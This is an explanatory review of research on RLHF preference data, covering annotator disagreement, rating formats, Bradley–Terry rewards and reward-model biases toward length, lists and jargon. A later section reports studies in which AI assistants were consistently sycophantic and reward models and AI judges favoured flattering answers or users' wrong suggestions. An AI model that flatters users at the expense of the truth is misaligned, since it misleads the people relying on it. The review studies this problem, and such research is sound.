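A more basic problem is that a scheme can reduce toxicity without representing its raters well. Suppose half the raters find a blunt joke toxic and half do not. A developer who trained the model never to tell such jokes would get a better score than one who reproduced the split, even though the first model ignores half the raters. The tests of combining rules were meant to show how to preserve minority opinions, so a measure that always improves as toxicity falls is an odd way to judge those rules.

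A model can also become less toxic by becoming less useful. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and most of the models did about as well as before on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, which is some evidence that this did not happen here. But Ali and colleagues did not measure how helpful the trained models' answers were, though they had collected helpfulness ratings. A more direct test would have new participants from the same groups rate those answers on all five qualities.

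The best scheme depends on what the model is for. A company that wants a moderation tool to catch as much abuse as possible might reasonably choose the scheme that lowers toxicity most. For a chatbot meant to reflect its users' views, a better measure would be how accurately each scheme predicts the ratings of people whose labels were not in the training data.

### When simple scoring works best

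*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares rating formats using training sets with the same instructions and number of preference pairs, which makes the results easier to interpret. The AI annotator, Meta's large open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored responses from 0 to 9. In the simplest format, it scored one response at a time. In the others, it scored two together, sometimes with guidelines or a request to explain its scores. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO.

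| What the AI annotator did | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Scored one response | 43.45 |
| Scored two together | 41.47 |
| Scored two with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Scored two with explanations | 41.75 |
| Scored two with general guidelines and explanations | 41.23 |
| Scored two with detailed guidelines and explanations | 40.33 |

Scoring responses one at a time gave the best average, about two points above scoring them together. Detailed guidelines did worst, and the researchers suggest this may be because a checklist limited what the annotator considered. The same general pattern held with a different AI annotator and another set of instructions.

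The model trained on single-response scores did best both on MT-Bench, where a judge scores individual answers, and on ArenaHard, where a judge compares two. Its advantage therefore did not depend on the evaluation using the same format as its training feedback.

It doesn't follow that people should label data this way. He and colleagues suspect that seeing two responses at once overloads the AI annotator, but a person reading two short answers may not have that difficulty. The side-by-side formats also required the annotator to score each response rather than simply choose between A and B.

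In this study, averaging five scores per response from the AI annotator, each generated with some randomness, lowered the trained model's score by 1.9 points compared with using a single, non-random score. This is consistent with the good result for averaging people's toxicity ratings, because three people may notice different problems in a response, whereas five scores from one model mostly repeat the same judgment with random variation.

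He and colleagues also varied the gap between the scores of the two responses in each training pair. Gaps of two or three points worked best, outperforming a gap of one by 1.29 points on average and gaps of four or more by 5.42. Llama 2's margin, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that annotators consider furthest apart. The two results may be compatible, because Meta used its margin to train a reward model, while He and colleagues trained a language model directly. But developers have reason to test whether the pairs with the largest gaps deserve extra weight.

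Pairs also worked better when the preferred response had a high score. With the gaps between responses kept similar, pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. Plain comparisons don't capture this difference, because the label is the same whether the responses would have scored 9 and 7 or 3 and 1.

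## Disagreement between annotators in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref

A majority label doesn't record how many annotators disagreed with it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and studied why the annotators disagreed and what reward models learn from the pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on.

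### How often annotators preferred different responses

Both datasets consist mainly of requests that real users sent to chatbots, each with two possible responses.

| | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | About 12,000 | About 10,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| Annotators in total | About 1,000, all in the United States | 189 |
| Task | Score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness | Pick the better response or a tie, and say whether it is slightly or significantly better |
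| Diverging preferences | 24% | 39% |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 15% | 11% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.389 | 0.268 |

To compare the two datasets, Zhang's team converted HelpSteer2's scores into preferences. They treated a one-point gap between the responses as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had a significant preference.

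Annotators disagreed on more of the pairs in MultiPref, but pairs where they strongly preferred opposite responses were more common in HelpSteer2. Neither comparison shows which group of annotators was more divided. MultiPref's annotators marked a response as significantly better themselves, whereas HelpSteer2 inferred this by subtracting one score from another. The prompts and the number of votes per pair also differed, and disagreement is more likely among five votes than among three.

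HelpSteer2's first release hid most of the disagreement between its annotators. It contained about 10,000 pairs, excluded pairs with high disagreement, and gave only average scores. Developers who trained on that version used data in which annotators seemed to agree more than they had.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

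| Cause | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in a response | 24% | 14% |
| Unclear request | 22% | 20% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 22% | 14% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 4% | 5% |
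| Refusal for safety reasons | 0% | 16% |
| Two different refusals | 0% | 20% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the question in 356 words, and the other replied in 53 that it depends on the person. A HelpSteer2 user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. The request can be read either way. In a third case, a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and the annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot should have refused.

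Safety refusals probably appear only in MultiPref because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

The researchers conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and that most reflect individual taste rather than error. But they inferred the causes by reading the responses, so they could not distinguish an annotator who preferred the short answer about necklaces from one who clicked the wrong button. Their agreement on the causes was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The taxonomy therefore shows that most disagreements could have a good reason. Finding out whether they did would require asking the annotators for their reasons and letting them withdraw mistaken labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for natural language inference data.

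### Why a split vote produces a decisive reward

Suppose that four annotators judge the two answers about boiling eggs, and that three prefer the long one (B) and one prefers the short one (A). Let g be B's reward minus A's. If the developer trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on all four labels, the average loss for this pair is

loss = −¾ log σ(g) − ¼ log σ(−g)

This loss is lowest when σ(g) = ¾, so the best gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, as it was for Llama 2's loss without a margin. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the vote for A by more than it lowers the loss on the three votes for B.

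If the developer first reduces the four votes to the majority label, the second term disappears and the loss is −log σ(g). This loss is 0.29 when the gap g is 1.1, 0.05 when it is 3, and 0.007 when it is 5. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, training on this label alone would push the rewards apart without limit. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and the same model has to fit thousands of other pairs.

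The effect of a reward gap depends on β, the constant for how strongly reward counts. If β is 1 and the starting language model gives A and B equally often, a gap of 1.1 raises B's share to 75%, which matches the annotators' votes, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. If β is 5, even the correct gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds of B by 3⁵, or 243, and the model gives B, the long answer, 99.6% of the time. Keeping the dissenting label therefore doesn't ensure that a chatbot's answers are as varied as its annotators' preferences.

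### What the trained reward models did

Zhang's team trained reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label as a separate training example. They then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For the Bradley–Terry models, the table gives the average probability that a model assigned to the response it scored higher. For the regression models, which predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores directly, it gives the average difference between the two responses' predicted scores.

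| Reward model | Training labels | Pairs with an agreed winner | Pairs that most called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | Combined | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | All | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | Combined | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | All | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | Combined | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | All | 0.68 | 0.34 |

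The regression model trained on combined labels had an average gap of 1.22 on diverging pairs, 22% smaller than on agreed pairs. On diverging pairs with significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, or 15% smaller than on agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging and agreed pairs as similar, but this model's scores did differ between them to some extent. However, the gap widened as the disagreement became stronger, when it should have narrowed.

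Training on all the labels made the models less decisive, as the calculation for the egg pair suggests, but it did so on every kind of pair, including those with an agreed winner. The models still failed to tell divisive pairs from agreed ones. This is probably because ln 3 is the best gap for a pair whose votes were in the training data. For a new pair, the model would have to predict disagreement from the text alone, and a single reward per response gives it no good way to represent that disagreement. A gap near zero may mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, or that annotators are evenly split, with strong preferences on both sides.

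Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge, using a standard prompt for comparing chatbot answers. It picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs with an agreed winner (73%), and in 43% of agreed ties. Where annotators had disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it favoured the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who collected preference data from such a judge would get a clear label for most divisive pairs and no record that people would have disagreed.

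### Rewards with a spread

Zhang's team then trained reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. In their main version, the rewards that different people would give response A follow a bell curve with mean μ_A and spread s_A. The difference between two responses is also a bell curve:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)

The first term is the average difference and the second is its variance. The correlation ρ reflects people's tendency to give similar responses similar rewards. During training, the researchers set it higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The thresholds for B are the negatives of these. Training matches the predicted shares of these five labels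 to the annotators' shares.

In the following example, A is one point better on average in both rows, and only the spread of the difference changes.

| Spread | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

An ordinary reward model would treat the two cases alike, although in the second about 23% of people prefer B.

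To test the method, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model separated pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions from pairs on which they agreed. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicted correctly. The five-score version predicts how likely people are to give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

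| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-score version | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy, but from a poor starting point. A model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks a divisive pair below a non-divisive one about a third of the time, so a developer who used it to remove divisive pairs would miss many and discard many that aren't divisive.

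The five-score version may be more useful for finding examples for people to check. Zhang and colleagues ran it on WildBench, a benchmark that a language model grades, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the grader had preferred compliance every time. They did not train a language model on the distributional rewards, so how those rewards would affect a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

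### Hidden context and the Borda count

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out what an ordinary reward model learns from people who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's expertise or what they assume the user wants. They proved that when hidden context affects the comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average share of wins against the alternatives.

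The result follows from the condition for the best fit. If annotators compare every pair equally often, then for each response i

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j p_ij

where p_ij is the share of people who prefer i to j. The right side is i's total share of wins. On the left, a response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has a higher total. The order of the rewards must therefore match the order of the Borda counts.

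Suppose 100 people compare three answers about boiling eggs: a single line, a short list and a full page. Sixty like the single line best and the full page least. The other 40 want some detail, so they like the short list best, then the full page, then the single line.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 60% against the list, 60% against the page | 60% | 1.24 |
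| Short list | 40% against the line, 100% against the page | 70% | 1.55 |
| Full page | 40% against the line, 0% against the list | 20% | 0 |

The short list gets the highest reward, and the model predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the single line, but 60% actually prefer the single line. If the developer had left out the full page, the single line would have come first. Choosing which responses to show annotators is part of the annotation scheme, so this scheme bias arises without any error or any change in what people want.

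One could defend the short list as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but other cases are harder to defend. For example, a user might ask for a cake recipe when three-quarters of annotators slightly prefer a walnut cake to a plain one and the other quarter are allergic to nuts. If the walnut cake is worth 1 point more than the plain one to the majority and 10 points less to those with allergies, it is worse by 1.75 points on average. The reward model would still score it ln 3 higher, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

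The reversal in the egg example can only occur when a prompt has at least three responses. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have two per prompt, so the Borda count for a single prompt is the same as the vote share. But a reward model learns general patterns across prompts, such as how much to reward length, and those patterns can still depend on which kinds of response the developer happened to include.

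Siththaranjan et al. also proposed learning a mean and a spread for each reward. When Zhang et al. trained this version on these datasets, it detected divisive pairs better than chance (an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2) but predicted preferences much less accurately than the other models. The training method ignored ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, which may explain the lower accuracy.

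### Disagreement as noise

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that one response is better and that annotators sometimes fail to see it. If so, averaging more votes brings the label closer to the truth. Anthropic's early data offer some support for this view, because its largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than individual crowdworkers did.

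Averaging labels only removes errors that point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if stressful work changed what annotators reward. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If annotators gave 20% of the labels under strain, and strain raised their chance of choosing an emotionally validating response from 50% to 65%, the overall share would rise from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap would rise by about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not bring it back to 50%.

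Shared working conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within each group is 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who compare chatbot answers. But the same calculation applies to any shared influence, including a phrase in the guidelines.

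### Disagreement as something to keep

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself. In their account, researchers first discarded disagreement as noise, and later treated it as a signal that could make models more accurate. They think even the later view is too narrow, because under it, researchers value people's differences only when those differences improve a score. A chatbot that advises millions of people should reflect the variety of their values, even if that doesn't improve its benchmark scores.

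Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit annotators who represent the intended users and to publish each person's labels, as HelpSteer2 now does. A chatbot still has to give one answer, but they point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and also record the dissenting opinions. A model could similarly give a decision and explain the strongest disagreement with it. This would work better for questions about ethics than for questions about how long an answer should be, since a reply cannot be both one line and a full page.

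Their argument holds only if at least some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest that some of it does, because the students they studied agreed with themselves across two rating formats more than they agreed with one another within either format. Xu and colleagues rely mainly on Zhang's taxonomy for preference data and concede that it is still difficult to separate legitimate variation from error.

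Chua, Lee and colleagues argue in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) that picking one winner also discards responses that most people would accept. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on locally relevant topics. Each prompt had three responses and was shown to three participants, who could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two participants. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can acceptably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

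The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have produced the same result. Under a stricter test, which requires all three people to accept at least two of the responses, the observed figure is 21.5% and the random figure is about 18%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had real grounds for accepting different responses. For instance, one group unanimously accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two of its three members also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

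Annotators can accept several responses without disagreeing with each other. Xu and colleagues distinguish disagreement from ties, in which several people are equally happy with both options. Much of what Chua and colleagues found may be ties. Their study supports letting annotators say that two responses are both good, but it doesn't show that people in plural societies hold conflicting preferences about them.

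### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Both sides of this debate assume that annotators have preferences to average or preserve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The respondent has no opinion but answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The paper also describes constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

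A three-to-one vote for the long answer about eggs may mean that three people firmly prefer it and one firmly prefers the short answer. It may also mean that none of the four has a firm view, and each would choose the long answer on three days out of four. A reward model receives the same labels in both cases, but personalising the chatbot would help only the first group.

Researchers can tell them apart by asking the same person again. Ghafouri's team looked for cases of this in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The team used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of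 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

### Whether the prompts were similar enough

Most of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM are not a fair test of consistency, because people can reasonably give different scores to different answers to the same question. All but one of the pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had practically identical responses. The 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were all the same are much more convincing evidence of inconsistency. One participant gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

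Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, the same person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or routine exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and none concerned questions of value or taste. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' claim that the problem is common for the value judgements that matter most to alignment. But the pattern is partly a result of their method, because they reserved the label for content on which they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference. The 44 cases also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

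The PluriHarms test has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the second asked the same about teenagers of 14 to 16. Someone who rated those prompts 20 points apart would count towards the 36%, even though the researchers expected a difference.

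One researcher judged the remaining three pairs equivalent. On these, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| Pair judged equivalent | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives; where its chief executive went to college | 5% |
| How a security researcher finds an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them"; detailed steps for someone studying the subject | 22% |
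| Overriding a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms; maximising its power while suppressing automatic shutdown | 24% |

Even in these pairs, the two prompts do not make quite the same request. One security prompt includes the phrase "without exploiting them", which signals good intentions that the other does not express. The reactor prompts received average ratings of 80 and 65, so many annotators seem to have noticed the same difference in wording. The person who rated them 100 and 0 is harder to excuse. These pairs show that wording affects judgements of harm, but there are too few of them to estimate reliably how often those judgements are empty.

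Repeating the same item would avoid the argument about similarity. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass this test, even if the developer had meant something else.

### The harm labels that flipped

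Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This figure doesn't come from the similar pairs. The researchers grouped PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for random prompts

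The expected variance comes from the same person's ratings, so the measure allows for people who use more of the scale. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from the more consistent or the less consistent half. In an appendix, they report that the label flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

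The more consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But a theme contains both mild and severe prompts, which a careful annotator should rate differently. Someone who rated every prompt about animal cruelty 100 would have no variance and count as perfectly consistent, while someone who rated a story about children teasing a cat 40 and a graphic account of the cat's torture 95 would look less consistent, despite having paid more attention. The filter may therefore keep annotators who apply blanket rules and remove some who distinguish between mild and severe prompts.

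The flipped labels show that the choice of annotators can change what a dataset records as harmful, but not that the excluded people lacked real opinions. To show that, Ghafouri and colleagues would need evidence that the same people also changed their ratings when they saw an identical prompt again. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

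## Length, lists and flattery in preference data

Length was the most common reason annotators of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref disagreed about which response was better. If annotators split evenly over length, their labels don't train a reward model to favour long or short answers. But if the labels lean slightly one way, training can turn that into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that the length of responses correlated with their preference labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. All five were consistently sycophantic on four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred,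 and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a correct one.

These findings make the labels a plausible cause. But a correlation doesn't show what annotators or models are responding to, because long responses often contain more information and agreeable ones are often right.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

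OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. In the paper's example for jargon, an answer about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original, because rewriting can change an answer in other ways too.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise, which is a weakness because they knew what they hoped to find.

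The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority. A high skew is not a fault if people have the same preference. A model choosing at random would score about 50% on both measures.

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the same public dataset, Skywork. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For example, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

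Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with winning the comparison. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the change of sign is more important than the ratio, because it means that on average the model favored features that people slightly disfavored.

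Three commercial language models that acted as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

### What the training labels explain

To find out whether the models had learned these preferences from their labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They argue that such imbalances let reward models learn the features as shortcuts and then rely on them too much.

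| | Lists | Jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs won by the response with the feature | 65.5% | 54.4% |
| New pairs in which people chose it | About 90% | 20.9% |
| New pairs in which reward models chose it | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| New pairs in which models and people conflicted | About 15% | Over 50% |

The imbalance in the labels matches the models' preferences but not their miscalibration. Lists had the larger imbalance but the lowest miscalibration of all five features, because people preferred lists as much as the models did. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% isn't evidence of exaggeration either, because even a tiny bonus for lists makes a reward model choose the list every time when two responses are otherwise equal.

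The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, which is about what one would expect from labels split 54 to 46. People clearly disliked jargon in these pairs, but the models did not learn this dislike from the labels, so they disagreed with people about as often as a coin toss would.

People may also have judged jargon differently in the two datasets because its context differed. In the training pairs, technical terms may accompany a better answer to a technical question, whereas in the new pairs GPT-4o added them to answers to ordinary questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

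The models' bias towards long and vague responses is harder to explain by the training labels. Each feature's correlation with being chosen was about the same in those labels as in the new human judgements. In the new pairs, people usually chose the shorter response, so models trained on labels with a similar leaning should have done the same. Instead, the models favoured the longer response, and chose the vague version about 61% of the time.

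Most of the labels also came from models, although the paper refers to "human-chosen" responses. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labelled 59,539 of the original 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and people labelled only the remaining 17%. The four reward models used a later version of about 77,000 pairs, from which Liu and colleagues had removed some of the pairs labelled by ArmoRM, but models had still labelled more than 80% of the pairs.

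The 65.5% therefore mostly describes ArmoRM's choices. Some of ArmoRM's preference for lists may come from its own human training labels, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not trace it to those labels. The preference may also have little to do with formatting, because half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are about mathematics, where answers written as numbered steps may be more likely to be correct.

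### The starting model, its size and AI-written responses

The starting models might explain a preference for length or vagueness if the labels don't. Liu and colleagues built the two largest of the four reward models on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, which had already learned from other people's or models' judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the four models, so readers can't see whether results differ between the two families or between small and large models.

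*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison for flattery. It tests five reward models, four of them among the best available, on questions that come with a user's suggested answer, and counts only the questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. A model that ignored the suggestions would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

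| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, on Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AI2, on Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The three Skywork models had the same training procedure, so the differences between them must come from the starting model. The small Qwen model followed wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the large one. Qwen and Llama models of the same size differed by only seven points. The two Llama models differed by 27.5 points, although they have the same size and pretraining. Their developers used different preference data, but also different training procedures, so the labels are only one possible reason. The set of questions also varied, because each model was tested only on those it answered correctly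 unaided.

A reward model might also learn to favour the style of the language models that wrote the responses it is trained on. Llama models, for example, wrote most of the responses in the Skywork data. Fein's team measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, relative to other models', and compared this with its reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some were positive and others negative, so reward models favour some styles and penalise others.

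GPT-4o wrote all the responses in Bharadwaj's new pairs, and its rewrites did not always change only one feature. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague response is divided into sections with labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific one is continuous prose. A reward model that preferred the vague version might have been responding to the layout.

### Retraining on corrected pairs

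Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. The original winner remained the preferred response, so the new pair taught the model that the feature goes with worse answers. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and added 250 ordinary examples for lists and jargon.

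The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

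Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But calibration clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The models had already matched people on lists and favoured flattery slightly less than people did, so pushing them further in the same direction could only move them away from human judgements.

The results for jargon and vagueness are good evidence that labels can change a reward model, since each model started from the same weights before and after the correction. They don't show that the original labels caused the fault, because new labels can also counteract a tendency from pretraining. It would help to compare the corrected models with others given the same amount of ordinary extra training. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't use the corrected reward models to train a chatbot.

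Corrections for length bias can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should prefer both correct versions to the wrong answer equally often. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, made the opposite mistake and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

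Reward models also penalise uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. OpenAI suspected the opposite fault in InstructGPT.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without new labels. To correct for length, they averaged a reward model's internal representations of long answers and of short ones, took the difference, and removed the component along that difference before the model calculated its reward. In the DeBERTa model, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 on a separate benchmark. The method also worked for uncertainty, but not for flattery, where a model that agreed less with users' wrong answers also agreed less with their right ones.

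### How a modest preference becomes a habit

Suppose a reward model has learned exactly the 65.5% preference for lists. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a list then scores higher than plain prose by

ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the first section's formula for the trained model, which multiplies a response's probability by exp(β · r), where r is the response's reward. The constant β is the inverse of the weight that training puts on staying close to the starting model. If that weight is 0.1, β is 10, and the odds of a list grow by a factor of e^6.4, or about 600.

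If a starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers, its odds of using one are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 600 gives about 150 to 1, so the trained model uses lists in more than 99% of its answers. The shares below come from the same calculation, also starting from 20%, for other penalty weights and for the 54.4% preference for jargon.

| Penalty weight | Answers with lists | Answers with jargon |
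|---|---|---|
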